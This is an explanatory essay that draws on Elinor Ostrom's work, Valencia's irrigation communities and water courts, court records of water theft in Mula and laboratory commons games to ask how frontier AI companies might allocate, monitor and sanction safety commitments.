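# Lessons from river basin and irrigation institutions for coordinating frontier AI developers

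## What do water users and AI developers have to agree on?

Farmers who share a canal, and governments that share a river, have to settle how much water each may take, who checks, and what happens to anyone who takes more. Some of the institutions they have built to do this have worked for centuries, while others have failed. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying why, and received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have a problem that looks similar at first. All of them would be safer if every company took costly precautions, but a company that takes them alone may fall behind its rivals. The water problem is older and simpler, and a small invented example can illustrate it.

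### Ten farms on one canal

Suppose ten farms share a canal with a single intake from a river. In most years the canal carries enough for everybody, but this summer is dry, and the intake will admit only 3,000 units of water over the season. Each farm needs 500 units for its best harvest, so together they could use 5,000. The six farmers nearest the intake take 500 units each, which empties the canal, and the last four farms harvest nothing.

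Suppose instead that everyone stops at 300 units. *Environmental variability and collective action* (Anderies, Janssen and colleagues, 2012) reports a laboratory game with five farms in which a field earned 20 tokens from 500 units of water, 15 tokens from 300, and nothing from less than 150. At those rates, the ten farms earn 120 tokens in total when six farmers take 500 units each and the other four harvest nothing, and 150 when all ten share equally. But to share equally, the six farmers who reach the water first would have to give up a quarter of their harvest so that the other four could have one.

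Farmers near the intake are the upstream users, and those further along are the downstream users, who receive what is left. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, call the two groups head-enders and tail-enders.

This pattern also appears on real canals. *Agricultural water allocation efficiency in a developing country canal irrigation system* (2017) reports flow-meter readings from a canal in Pakistan, where farms near the head got more water than farms near the tail, even after allowing for losses along the way. Rice farmers in northern Bangladesh often share a single groundwater pump. In *Who gets water?*, Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) had 60 farmers there play an irrigation game over 30 rounds. Players whose turn came later got less water and earned less, though this disadvantage largely disappeared when water was plentiful. A quota for each crop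 curbed the worst overuse but still left the last players short, because it did not change who went first. One canal and one game with 60 players are limited evidence, but the two results are consistent with each other and with the arithmetic, which implies that a user's place in the queue matters most in a dry year.

Canal water is what Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, calls a common-pool resource. It is hard, though possible, to keep people from using it, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Ostrom distinguishes the resource system, here the canal, from the units people draw from it, here the water. All ten farmers can use the canal at once, but water that soaks into one farmer's field is not available to the others.

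A public good is equally hard to keep from people, but one person's use of it does not leave less for others. A weather forecast is a standard example, since one farmer can listen to it without reducing what the neighbours can learn from it. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, sorts goods by how hard it is to exclude people and how much one person's use leaves for others, treating both as matters of degree. Food and clothing are private goods, easy to withhold and used up by whoever has them. A theatre can turn people away at the door, but one more spectator takes little from the others. The type of good predicts what will go wrong. Where exclusion is hard, people have a motive to enjoy the benefits and leave the costs to others, which economists call free-riding, while overuse is a danger only where use depletes the good.

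### Sharing the water and repairing the canal

A canal also needs upkeep, because silt builds up and gates rot or wash away. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of her 1990 book, Ostrom separates two problems that every group of water users has to solve: dividing the water, which she calls appropriation, and building and maintaining the works, which she calls provision.

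Canal repair is much like a public good, because everyone below a mended gate benefits, including farmers who did not help mend it. But Ostrom argues that repair is harder to provide than a pure public good, because it depends on how the water is divided. Farmers who think their share is unfair or unreliable have little reason to help with repairs.

Anderies and colleagues devised a game that shows how the two problems interact. They put 105 Arizona State University students in 21 groups of five and gave each player a fixed position along a simulated canal. In every round the players chatted for 40 seconds, decided how many of their ten tokens to spend on maintaining the irrigation works, and then had 50 seconds to open and close their gates. No player had enough tokens to maintain the works alone. The works lost 25 points of condition each round at first, and below a threshold they delivered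 no water.

The researchers calculated that a group would earn 575 tokens over ten rounds if everyone acted selfishly and 978 if everyone cooperated fully. The actual groups averaged between 750 and 791 in the first ten rounds, roughly halfway between the two. The two players furthest downstream spent less on the irrigation works than the others and still ended up with less.

In one group, the player in fourth position never paid anything towards the works, choosing to keep the ten tokens and do without water. The player in last place paid for a while, complained when the others left too little water, and contributed nothing in three of the first ten rounds. In round 14 the works fell below the threshold and the canal stopped delivering water. The group never got it running again. The players were students playing for about twenty dollars each, and a farmer with a family to feed might cooperate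 more or less than they did. Even so, the case shows why upstream farmers sometimes share water: they need other people's labour. Ostrom and Gardner build on this point, describing how bargaining over upkeep can leave farmers at both ends of a canal better off.

How much sharing water helps also depends on local physical conditions. Ostrom points out that on some canals, a farmer near the head can take less water with little loss and raise yields downstream considerably. On others, the surplus would have drained to the lower farms anyway, so taking less at the head adds nothing. Farmers often have to learn by trial and error which kind of canal they have.

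### Canals inside a country, rivers between governments

People have built institutions for sharing water at two quite different scales. An irrigation community is an association of farmers on one canal system who make and enforce their own rules for sharing water. They typically elect officers, pay fees, settle their own disputes and maintain the canal. They know one another, and a state with courts and police backs them.

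A river basin agreement is a compact or treaty between states, provinces or countries on using a river they share. UN-Water, which coordinates the United Nations' work on water, counts 313 rivers and lakes that two or more countries share. In the World Bank's *Indicator* entry on such waters, an arrangement between countries can be anything from a treaty to a memorandum of understanding between ministries, but it counts as operational only if it meets four conditions, including having a joint body or mechanism. UN-Water reports that in the 117 countries with a usable figure, operational arrangements cover an average of 59 per cent of the basin area each country shares with its neighbours.

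The parties to a river agreement are few and powerful, and an upstream country may need nothing from the country downstream. Provinces of one country usually have a backstop authority, meaning a government or court that can impose terms if they fail to agree, but sovereign states generally do not.

### What the AI developers share

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of late 2026, three American companies lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek follow some months behind. The field is small largely because compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models, is expensive. Only a handful of firms and states have access to chip clusters large enough for frontier training (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*).

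The leading developers each publish a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards a model needs given its capabilities. For instance, a company might commit to blocking certain requests and guarding a model more closely against theft if tests show that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Ostrom calls something a rule only if most of the people it affects know about it and expect others to watch for breaches and punish them. By that test, a framework that only its own author checks is closer to a declaration of intent than to a rule.

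The companies have reason to want more than declarations, because they share a danger. If somebody used one company's model to design and release a virus, employees of rival companies would fall ill too, and those companies would probably face the same public anger and emergency laws. Protection against such an event therefore looks like a public good, because nobody can reserve it for the companies that paid for it, and one company's protection doesn't reduce another's. A developer that holds back a model for three months of extra testing bears the lost revenue alone but shares the added safety with everyone, including any competitor that used the delay to catch up.

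AI developers also share suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use, whether Nvidia or Google designed them, and a few large cloud companies rent out much of the capacity. Google develops AI, designs chips and rents computing capacity to some of its competitors. Chinese developers have a partly separate supply. Compute resembles canal water in one way, since a chip that is busy with one company's training run cannot serve another's. Ostrom's 1990 examples of common-pool resources include the mainframe computer, whose users competed for time on one machine. But a chip seller can turn a customer away much more easily than farmers can keep a neighbour from opening a gate at night. It is still unclear whether either the danger or the chip supply is enough like a river for water institutions to be a guide.

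OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answer to one national government and its courts, as irrigators in a single valley do. An agreement that also bound Chinese companies would have to hold between two governments with no authority above them, like a treaty between countries that share a river.

### Allocation, monitoring and sanctioning

Ostrom reduces the temptation to cheat to a short inequality. Let C be what a user gains at a given moment by keeping to the rules, B what the same user gains by breaking them, and S the penalty if somebody detects the breach. Keeping to the rules pays when

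C > B − S.

Poor monitoring can make the penalty needed to deter theft too large to collect. At the head of the ten-farm canal, C is 15 tokens and B is 20, so a penalty of just over 5 tokens removes the temptation to steal if every theft is caught. If the monitor catches only one theft in five, a farmer who goes by average returns will stop only when the penalty exceeds 25 tokens, which is more than the best harvest on the canal.

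Any agreement of this kind involves three tasks: allocation (deciding who may take what and who owes what), monitoring (checking whether the parties comply) and sanctioning (penalizing breaches). The table's entries for developers are inferences by analogy.

| Task | On a canal | Among frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | How much water each farm may take and when, and how much labour or money it owes | Which models a company may train or release, with which safeguards, and who bears the cost of delay |
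| Monitoring | Who watches the gates and measures the flow | Who tests the models and confirms that the safeguards are in place |
| Sanctioning | What a farmer loses by taking water out of turn | What a company loses by breaking a safety commitment |

None of the tasks is much use without the others. "Without monitoring, there can be no credible commitment", Ostrom writes, and without credible commitment nobody has a reason to propose rules. Whoever patrols the canal at night or confronts a neighbour bears the burden personally, while every farm benefits, so the usual theoretical prediction is that each user will leave the job to somebody else. Ostrom began from the observation that some groups do it anyway.

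Some farmers have managed it, but the idea that AI companies could do the same is a hypothesis, partly because of the scope of Ostrom's evidence. *Governing the Commons* covers only small resources, each within one country, with between 50 and 15,000 users who depended heavily on them for income. It leaves out cases in which the users could do major harm to outsiders or could form a cartel and move the market price. Frontier AI involves a few very large companies in more than one country, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt do not work for any of them.

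Garrido-Merchán is more hopeful. He uses Ostrom's design principles, eight features that long-lasting common-pool institutions tend to share, to classify ways of governing data, compute, models, knowledge and energy in common. He calls the idea that these resources behave like commons his "organizing wager". But most of his examples are communities that pool something, such as data cooperatives and publicly funded computing centres. Competitors that must restrain one another have a harder task, closer to that of the six farmers at the top of the canal.

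Ostrom warned against basing policy on metaphors and gave forestry as her example. Many villages in Nepal, India and other countries had limited their own cutting for generations, but officials believed villagers could not manage forests and nationalised them. Some of the new agencies could not hire enough foresters to enforce their regulations, and paid those they hired so little that bribes became a regular part of their income. In practice, forests that villages had controlled became open to anyone.

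## How do irrigators share water, catch theft and punish it?

Irrigation communities on Spain's Mediterranean coast have shared water, monitored its use and punished rule-breakers for centuries, and several of them kept records. Ostrom recounts that 84 farmers from two canals near Valencia met in a monastery in May 1435 to approve written rules. The rules set out who had a right to water, how the farmers would share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, which officers they would elect and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Some of the customs dated from before 1238, when a Christian army took Valencia from its Muslim rulers.

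### Taking turns on the Turia

The farmland around Valencia depends on one river, the Turia. About 20,000 farmers there belong to ten irrigation communities. Most work very small plots. In Moncada, the largest community, 94 per cent of holdings cover less than a hectare. *Encounters with the moral economy of water* (Trawick, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador, 2014) describes how the system works today, using 113 interviews with farmers, officers and guards.

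Permanent weirs in the river send each main canal a fixed percentage of the flow, so when the flow halves, every canal gets half as much water. The traditional unit is the *fila*, which the Water Tribunal of Valencia's *History* describes as a share of the river, not a volume of water. The river is divided into 138 filas where the first canal begins, so a canal entitled to 14 would get about a tenth of the flow.

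Moncada, which lies upstream of the other communities, normally uses about half the river all week. The other nine take turns using the remaining half. Those on the right bank irrigate from Monday until midday on Thursday, and those on the left bank from then until Sunday.

Within each canal, water goes from field to field, normally from the top down. In some communities, farmers who want their turn write their names on a blackboard at the head of the canal. In others, they must reach their field before the neighbour below starts to irrigate. A farmer who arrives while that neighbour is irrigating waits, and one who arrives after the neighbour has finished loses the turn until the next round.

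In Valencia the right to water belongs to the land, and a larger field has a larger claim. But during a turn, farmers take what the crop needs. Custom limits the amount indirectly, because everyone either floods a levelled field to a depth of 5 to 10 centimetres or fills furrows to a depth of 10 to 15. About a fifth of the people interviewed denied that shares were proportional to land, usually because farmers take what the crop needs. Interviewees cared more about how often their turn came. Nearly all of them (96 per cent) agreed that turns came equally often for everyone within a community, and 86 per cent agreed that this also held between communities.

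The interviewers asked 113 people whether they agreed or disagreed with ready-made statements. Of these people, 48 were current or former officers and guards, who have reason to think well of the system. The answers are therefore better evidence of what the rule is than of how closely everyone follows it.

### When the river runs low

A severe drought began in 2005. Early the next year, the public authority that operates the dams on the Turia told the communities to halve their water use. Their elected heads, the syndics, responded with a traditional measure called *la dobla*. Moncada took the whole river for one week, and the other nine communities took it for the next. Most fields now got water every two weeks instead of every week, but at full flow. Farmers at the bottom of a canal waited no longer than those at the top, whereas on the imaginary ten-farm canal the whole shortage fell on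 the last four farms.

When Moncada needed to cut water use further, it limited orange trees, which survive dry spells better than vegetables, to one watering every 45 days without a vote. Water now skipped some fields, so farmers could no longer tell as easily whose turn it was, and the guards had to do most of the checking.

The drought was also easier for some farmers than for others. Many could buy water from private wells in the week when the river water went elsewhere. But about 60 per cent of the land in one community, Quart, and 52 per cent in another, Mestalla, had no private well within reach. Many farmers without access thought the communities should own the well water and share it the same way as the river.

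### The neighbour as guard

When irrigators take turns in a fixed order, the farmer whom a theft would hurt is well placed to see it. Suppose one farmer is irrigating and a second is next in line. The first would like to keep the gate open for an extra half-hour, but the second is waiting beside the canal to start on time. The second would like to start early, but the first is still in the field and would notice the flow drop. This monitoring takes neither farmer any extra effort because, as Ostrom puts it, it is "a by-product of their own strong motivations" to use their turns fully.

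This largely solves the problem of who will guard the canal, because the farmer who watches is the one who would lose the water. The top-down order also brings neighbours out to prepare and irrigate adjoining fields at about the same time, so they can see one another. Of the people whom Trawick and colleagues interviewed, 94 per cent thought the rate of theft was low or lower still, and they generally gave this visibility as the main reason.

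Each community also employs professional guards, who distribute the water and report offences. Farmers watch the guards as well as one another, so someone is still watching the canal if a guard is lazy or corrupt. Both guards and farmers are accountable monitors, meaning that they answer to the water users or are users themselves. But farmers can monitor one another only because an open gate is easy to see, and competing AI developers cannot see one another's training runs in the same way.

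### A court that meets on Thursdays

A guard or farmer who catches an offender can take the case to the Water Tribunal, which meets every Thursday at midday outside Valencia's cathedral. Its judges are the syndics, who are farmers themselves. (Moncada has its own court.) The accuser and the accused each tell their side and may bring witnesses, and the judges question them. There are no lawyers. The syndic of the canal concerned takes no part in the verdict. The others decide on the spot, following that canal's rules. A clerk writes down the decision but not the argument.

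The Water Tribunal of Valencia deals with offences from the previous week and can postpone a case for no more than 21 days, according to its *Key features*. The judges are unpaid and charge no court costs, although the accused must cover the travel expenses of the guard or bailiff. The judges are also subject to the court. The tribunal tells of one who took off his smock when somebody brought a complaint against him, stood among the accused until the verdict, and returned to his seat for the next case.

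The fines come from canal ordinances, many of which date from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The University of Valencia says the court converts the old sums into euros. Nobody records the arguments, so it is hard to tell how Valencia's judges decide what an offender deserves. A smaller town further south provides better evidence.

### Stealing water in Mula

Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2019), in *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, collected the records of every water trial in Mula, in the dry region of Murcia, from 1851 to 1948. Unlike in Valencia, owning land in Mula did not bring a right to water. Every Friday, if the dam was full enough, a corporation of water owners auctioned 40 lots, each for three hours of flow in the main canal. Buyers had to pay cash, and poor farmers could not borrow it. A farmer who ran short of money in a dry spell could let the fruit trees wither or steal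 water by opening a gate while someone else's water was passing.

It was easy to open a gate and steal water, and also easy to find out who had done it. If it had not rained, a flooded field whose owner had bought no water was usually enough to identify the thief. Sometimes the owner was innocent, for example when the water had leaked through a rabbit hole.

Of the 282 trials in 97 years, 175 ended in a guilty verdict. The average fine was a little over 5 pesetas, or about a day's wage. The bylaws capped fines at 25 pesetas, about a week's wage, but the judges exceeded the cap twice. They fined a miller 50 pesetas for stealing twice in one week, and five wealthy men an average of 65 pesetas for a plot to block the main canal and cheat at the auction. Convicted farmers also paid an average of 11 pesetas for the stolen water. That money normally went to the victim, and the fine went to the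 corporation.

Only seven of the 175 convictions involved repeat offenders, and nobody was convicted a third time. The repeat offenders paid between 20 and 25 pesetas, roughly 15 more than people convicted for the first time. In August 1906 the court tried five men who had taken canal water in jugs to plant potatoes. It fined them two pesetas each, because it was their first offence, and warned them that the next fine would be larger.

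The judges also considered who had stolen from whom. Defendants with the title Don, a sign of wealth, paid about 7 pesetas more than others. Thieves whose victim was a Don paid about 5 pesetas less, even though they had typically taken more water.

### Why a small fine can deter

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. Donna and Espín-Sánchez use a model to explain how even a first fine of a day's wage could deter somebody whose harvest was at stake.

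In the model, farmers differ in two ways that a judge cannot observe. Some temporarily need water badly, and some are permanently greedy, which means that punishment bothers them less. The judge wants farmers in need to take the water, since it does more good on their dying trees than on an average field, and wants everyone else to leave it alone. A second offence suggests greed, because need is temporary, so the judge punishes it more heavily.

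This makes a first theft worse for the thief than the small fine suggests, because the thief loses the chance to pay only a small fine later, when a drought might make stealing necessary.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the fine is 5 pesetas for a first offence and 25 for a second, and every thief is caught. After paying for the water, a farmer in need gains 18 pesetas from a theft, and a farmer not in need gains 10. Each farmer will have one more chance to steal only if a later drought puts them in need, and there is a 50% chance of that.

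Take a farmer who is not in need today. With a clean record, stealing in the later drought would bring 18 − 5 = 13 pesetas. With a conviction, the fine of 25 would exceed the gain of 18, so the farmer would not steal and would gain nothing. Stealing today therefore throws away an even chance of 13 pesetas, and its full price is

5 + ½ × 13 = 11.5 pesetas.

That is more than the 10 pesetas the theft would bring, so the farmer leaves the gate shut. A farmer in need today faces the same price but would gain 18 pesetas, so he or she opens the gate.

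A flat fine of 5 pesetas would not have deterred the first farmer, while one of 25 would have deterred both and left the second with dead trees. A flat fine of 15 would have deterred only the first, but it would have charged the second, who was already in trouble, three times as much. Donna and Espín-Sánchez describe the system as a form of insurance because it spares farmers in trouble that larger fine.

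Now suppose a greedy farmer minds each peseta of a fine only half as much as an ordinary farmer does. His first theft then costs him the equivalent of 7.5 pesetas: 2.5 for the fine and 5 for the lost leniency. He steals today without needing to, and will steal again in a drought, because the gain is 18 and a fine of 25 feels like only 12.5. An ordinary farmer with a conviction would not steal again, because the fine of 25 exceeds the gain, so in this example a second conviction does identify the greedy.

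The example assumes that every thief gets caught. If the guards caught only one in five, as in the ten-farm example, the expected price of the first theft would fall from 11.5 pesetas to less than 2. Donna and Espín-Sánchez infer from the trial narratives that thieves in Mula were very likely to be caught, but those narratives cover only thefts that came to court.

The pattern of fines fits the model, but it doesn't show that graduated fines kept theft low. There were only seven repeat offenders, and the judges may have fined the rich more simply because they could afford it. Mula also had no period of flat fines for comparison. Not every community punished repeat offenders more heavily. In records from 1443 and 1486, the historian Thomas Glick found people who stole several times in one year without receiving a large penalty. Donna and Espín-Sánchez caution that their results may not apply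 where water rights are tied to land, as in most of Mediterranean Spain.

### How rare was theft?

The best-known figure for theft on a Spanish canal comes from fifteenth-century Castellón, north of Valencia. Ostrom reasoned that if about 1,000 irrigators each had a turn every two weeks, they had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal. Officials recorded 200 cases of illegal taking, or one for every 125 opportunities.

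Donna and Espín-Sánchez made a similar estimate for Mula, where the court convicted about two people a year. They assumed that each of 500 farmers had one opportunity a week to break the rules, and found a rate about a hundred times lower than Castellón's. For Valencia, Trawick and colleagues used court records from 1945 to 2002, which show between 1 and 49 fines for theft a year. They report two cases per million acts of irrigation, but their own counts give about 170 per million.

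| Place and period | Recorded cases a year | Assumed opportunities a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castellón, fifteenth century | 200 | 25,000 | 1 in 125 |
| Valencia, 1945–2002 | 15.6 | 90,000 | about 1 in 5,800 |
| Mula, 1851–1948 | 2 | 26,000 | 1 in 13,000 |

The denominators are rough and measure different things. Castellón's counts turns at irrigating, while Mula's counts every farmer in every week, including weeks when the farmer bought no water. Mula sold at most 40 lots a week, or 2,080 a year. If each lot counts as one turn, Mula's rate becomes about one in 1,000, which is an eighth of Castellón's rate rather than a hundredth. No count is obviously correct, since a farmer could steal only while water was running past the field.

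The numerators are also incomplete, because they include only cases that reached an official. They omit thefts that nobody noticed or that two neighbours settled between themselves. In Mula, most of the trials without a conviction began when a farmer complained of receiving too little water and the guards could not find a flooded field. Some of those farmers may have lost water to a thief whom nobody caught. The 200 cases in Castellón may include offences other than theft, because Trawick and colleagues describe them as fines for breaking the rules in general.

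A low count of offences can mean that farmers were honest or that nobody was checking. Castellón's relatively high count, a fine every other day among 1,000 farmers, at least shows that somebody was checking. Moncada's court handled 8 complaints of theft in six years of normal rain and 16 in six drought years, among more than 9,800 farmers. Recorded theft there rose when water was scarce but stayed low. It was rare across all these places, though how much theft went unrecorded is unknown.

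### Who ran the canals?

In Mula, only farmers who owned a share in the water, about 200 of the 500, could vote for the judges or become one. The rest could sue and be sued. Each water owner had one vote until 1895, after which votes depended on the number of shares. The judges therefore had water to sell, and they tried people accused of taking water without paying. Their fines nevertheless fell more heavily on the rich. But the poor needed leniency partly because they had to pay cash at the auction, and Donna and Espín-Sánchez accept that access to credit would have helped them more than leniency did.

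Valencia has a more democratic reputation, and its Water Tribunal presents itself as a court whose judges are chosen by the irrigators. The historian Peris-Albentosa (2014), in *El ejercicio de la autonomía local en las acequias de la Huerta*, disputes much of this picture for the centuries before 1900. The right to attend a canal's general meeting belonged to the owner of a field, even if a tenant farmed it. At times tenants farmed between 75 and 90 per cent of the land, so most of the people who irrigated had no vote. A small committee drawn from the city's elite held the real power.

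The city and the crown also intervened, above all in droughts. In 1321, at the city's request, the king ordered that when water was short, the towns upstream and the canals around Valencia should take turns using the whole river for four days each. In August 1722 a city mace-bearer went to the house of Moncada's chief water officer and told him that Moncada must give the other canals two days of water. The officer replied that some crops would die, but was told that he had to obey.

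In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) nevertheless upholds the central claim of Ostrom and the scholars she relied on, that water users around Valencia had a great deal of freedom to run their own canals. Kings and councils preferred to delegate the work. But a stronger authority above the users could order an upstream canal to let water pass in a dry year.

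## Which rules do lasting water institutions share, and how good is the evidence?

Farmers around Valencia share water by taking turns, while Mula sold it by auction. Ostrom found similar variety when she compared canals in Spain and the Philippines with mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, all of which local people had managed for generations. The differences often had practical causes. Alicante, on the same coast as Valencia, has stored water behind a dam since 1594, so farmers at its Sunday auction know roughly how much water an hour of flow will bring. Farmers on canals without a reservoir could not estimate this as reliably, and they took turns.

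*Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009) reports that Ostrom tried hard to find particular rules that went with success, but failed. She then looked for more general features, and her 1990 book lists eight, which she called design principles.

| Principle | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | In Valencia, the right to water belongs to particular fields |
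| Rules that fit | Rules suit local conditions, and those who get more contribute more | In a Philippine federation of nine canal groups, the three that supply 48 per cent of the labour and materials get 55 per cent of the water |
| Collective choice | Most users can take part in changing the rules | Local water groups in Nishikanbara, Japan, revise their own daily rules |
| Monitoring | Those who check on users answer to them or are users themselves | The next farmer in line watches the gate |
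| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise | Mula's judges fined repeat offenders more than first offenders |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Valencia's water court meets every Thursday, without lawyers |
| Right to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules | Valencia's kings mostly left the canals to the people who used them |
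| Nested organisation | Small groups belong to larger ones that handle wider problems | Each Valencian canal runs its own turns, and the canals together share out the river in a drought |

The last principle applies only to resources that are part of a larger system. Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that an institution needs every item on it to survive.

### Why most users obey

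Farmers who agree to a rule in spring may still want to break it in August. Ostrom explains why most of them keep it by borrowing an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied taxpayers. Levi argued that people pay tax fairly willingly if they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and believe that others are paying too. The threat of punishment matters mainly because it reassures honest taxpayers that others aren't taking advantage of them.

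On this account, water users make a conditional commitment, a promise to follow a rule as long as specified others follow it too. Ostrom's version allows an exception for dire emergencies.

This gives farmers a selfish reason to monitor. A farmer who has promised to comply only if others do needs to know whether they are complying. Walking the length of the canal one night and finding every gate shut provides that information, though the usual theory treats the walk as an hour wasted for the neighbours' benefit. If a gate is open, the farmer can find out why, help decide on the penalty, and reconsider the promise if the same neighbour keeps offending.

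A small fine stops the theft and also shows the thief that others who try the same thing will probably be caught, so most other people are probably obeying the rules. A very large fine on someone in temporary trouble could cause enough resentment to make that person a worse neighbour.

In the field, Ostrom saw cooperation survive rule-breaking. She saw nothing like the pattern game theorists had often modelled, in which everybody stops cooperating for good after one breach. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka took wood illegally from the common forest, and almost everyone knew it. Inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, the villagers took wood only out of desperation, and the commons survived. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, a severe drought made it so tempting to break the irrigation dikes that the villagers could not rely even on the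 guards, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency was over.

The two villages differed in how much damage one cheat could do. A forest can survive some stolen wood, but a broken dike could ruin other farmers' crops. The more harm a single breach can cause, the closer compliance has to be to perfect before anyone can safely keep a conditional promise.

### A test on 77 cases

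Ostrom chose her cases because they had lasted. A feature they all share might be just as common among institutions that collapsed, so a proper test must include failures as well.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) scored 91 studies of the principles published after 1990, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Most concerned forests, irrigation, fisheries or pasture. The average score was 3.73, and the 24 irrigation studies averaged 3.92. The harshest criticism came from nine purely theoretical works, which averaged 2.33 and did not check the principles against cases.

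The reviewers also extracted 77 cases. They counted a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term management of the resource, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown in cooperation and management. They left the outcome blank if the author was ambiguous. For each principle, they recorded whether the community met it, did not meet it, or could not be classified. They split three of the principles in two, which made eleven comparisons, and the table gives six of them.

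| Feature | Cases with it | Cases without it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' benefits match their contributions | 11 successes, 1 failure | 1 success, 9 failures | 0.82 |
| Monitors answer to users or are users | 27 successes, 1 failure | 2 successes, 8 failures | 0.79 |
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 successes, 8 failures | 2 successes, 22 failures | 0.69 |
| Monitors of any kind | 32 successes, 10 failures | 3 successes, 18 failures | 0.59 |
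| Graduated sanctions | 13 successes, 7 failures | 4 successes, 12 failures | 0.40 |
| Nested organisation | 27 successes, 13 failures | 4 successes, 7 failures | 0.26 |

The effect size measures how well the presence of a feature predicts success. At 0, knowing whether a community has the feature is no help in guessing whether it succeeded. At 1, it gives the right answer every time. For monitors who answer to users, the calculation is

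(27 × 8 − 1 × 2) / √(28 × 10 × 29 × 9) = 214 / 270 = 0.79.

The four numbers under the root are the totals of cases with the feature, cases without it, successes and failures. Of the communities with such monitors, 96 per cent succeeded, compared with 20 per cent of those without. For graduated sanctions the figures are 65 and 25 per cent, and for nested organisation 68 and 36 per cent. If nested organisation made no difference, a result like this would still occur by chance between 6 and 7 per cent of the time, so it narrowly fails the usual 5 per cent test. The other ten comparisons passed it.

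The table's effect size of 0.82 for benefits that match contributions is calculated from Cox and colleagues' counts. They print 0.63, which does not fit those counts and would put accountable monitors clearly first. The order of the top two means little because it rests on only 22 cases.

Two forests in the hills of Nepal, both with paid guards, illustrate why it matters whom a monitor answers to. At Jylachitti, every household contributed to the guards' wages, and villagers supervised their work. At Dhulkhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and villagers did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much timber from Dhulkhel.

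### How far to trust the numbers

Each comparison left out many of the 77 cases because the original author had not mentioned the feature. Only 38 could be used for accountable monitors and 36 for graduated sanctions, and they were not the same cases. Of the 38 communities, 29 had succeeded, compared with only 17 of the 36, so the principles can be ranked only roughly. The missing cases could also bias the results, for instance if researchers describe who supervises the monitors mainly where the arrangement works well.

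The gaps also forced Cox and colleagues to test the principles one at a time. But good relations among a community's members may make it easier to appoint guards, agree on fines and settle disputes, and may also be why they look after their canal. Singleton and Taylor, two critics discussed in the review, argue that the real common feature of Ostrom's successful cases was "a community of mutually vulnerable actors". The reviewers accept that the list of principles is incomplete, but say this does not undercut the associations they found. Their test is also partly circular, because they counted a collapse of cooperation as failure, and a community that cannot cooperate is unlikely to have monitors who answer to it.

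When the reviewers' impression of a case differed from its author's, they followed the author. This limited their own bias but left the review open to the authors' bias. A researcher who admired Ostrom's list, for example, might have been too quick to find its principles in a thriving village. However, the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as strongly (3.97 on average) as the 60 that set out to evaluate them (3.60), which counts against that suspicion.

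The reviewers still had to judge whether a village "had" a principle, and they did not have a second person check every case. These judgements could change the results substantially. In the 2009 version of the review, 44 cases supported the principle of cheap ways to settle disputes and 2 went against it. A year later, after changes to the sample and the coding, 32 supported it and 10 went against it. The balance of evidence on accountable monitors barely changed, from 49 in favour and 5 against to 35 in favour and 3 against, which is a reason to take that result more seriously than the others. The three reviewers worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for comments, so an independent review would be stronger evidence than another version from the same group.

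Outcomes may also affect which rules a group adopts. In a sample of 48 irrigation systems in south India, Bardhan found more cooperation on those with a guard. But when Agrawal and Chhatre examined 95 community forests in the Indian Himalaya, those with guards were in worse condition. They attributed this to villagers hiring guards because the forest was already in trouble. A simple comparison would then make guards look useless or even harmful when they may be helping. It could also make guards look more effective than they are, because farmers on a prosperous canal can more easily afford one. Cox and colleagues report both studies but cannot settle the question, because their data only show which features and outcomes occurred together.

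### Promises and fines in the laboratory

Experiments make it easier to tell what effect a rule has, because the researcher decides which groups get which rules. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared groups that could make promises, groups that could punish one another, and groups that could do both.

Eight players each received tokens in every round. They could put a token into a safe investment that paid a fixed 5 cents, or into a shared pool that paid less per token the more the group put in. If X is the total number of tokens in the pool, the group's gain over the safe investment is proportional to

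X × (72 − X).

The best total is 36 tokens, which gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 points. But if a player who has 5 of those 36 tokens in the pool adds a sixth, each token earns 35 points instead of 36. That player's gain rises from 180 points to 210, while the other seven together lose 31. Every player has the same incentive to add tokens, and it disappears only when each has put in 8. The total is then 64, and the group gains 64 × 8 = 512 points, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

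*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarises these experiments. When players had ten tokens each and could not talk, they earned 37 per cent of the maximum, close to the prediction. With 25 tokens each, they could do more damage and earned slightly less than if they had ignored the pool. The remaining tests of punishment used this harder version.

| What players with 25 tokens could do | Share of possible gains, before the cost of punishing |
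|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Talk before each round | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% |
| Agree on their own limits and fines (the four groups that did so) | 93% |

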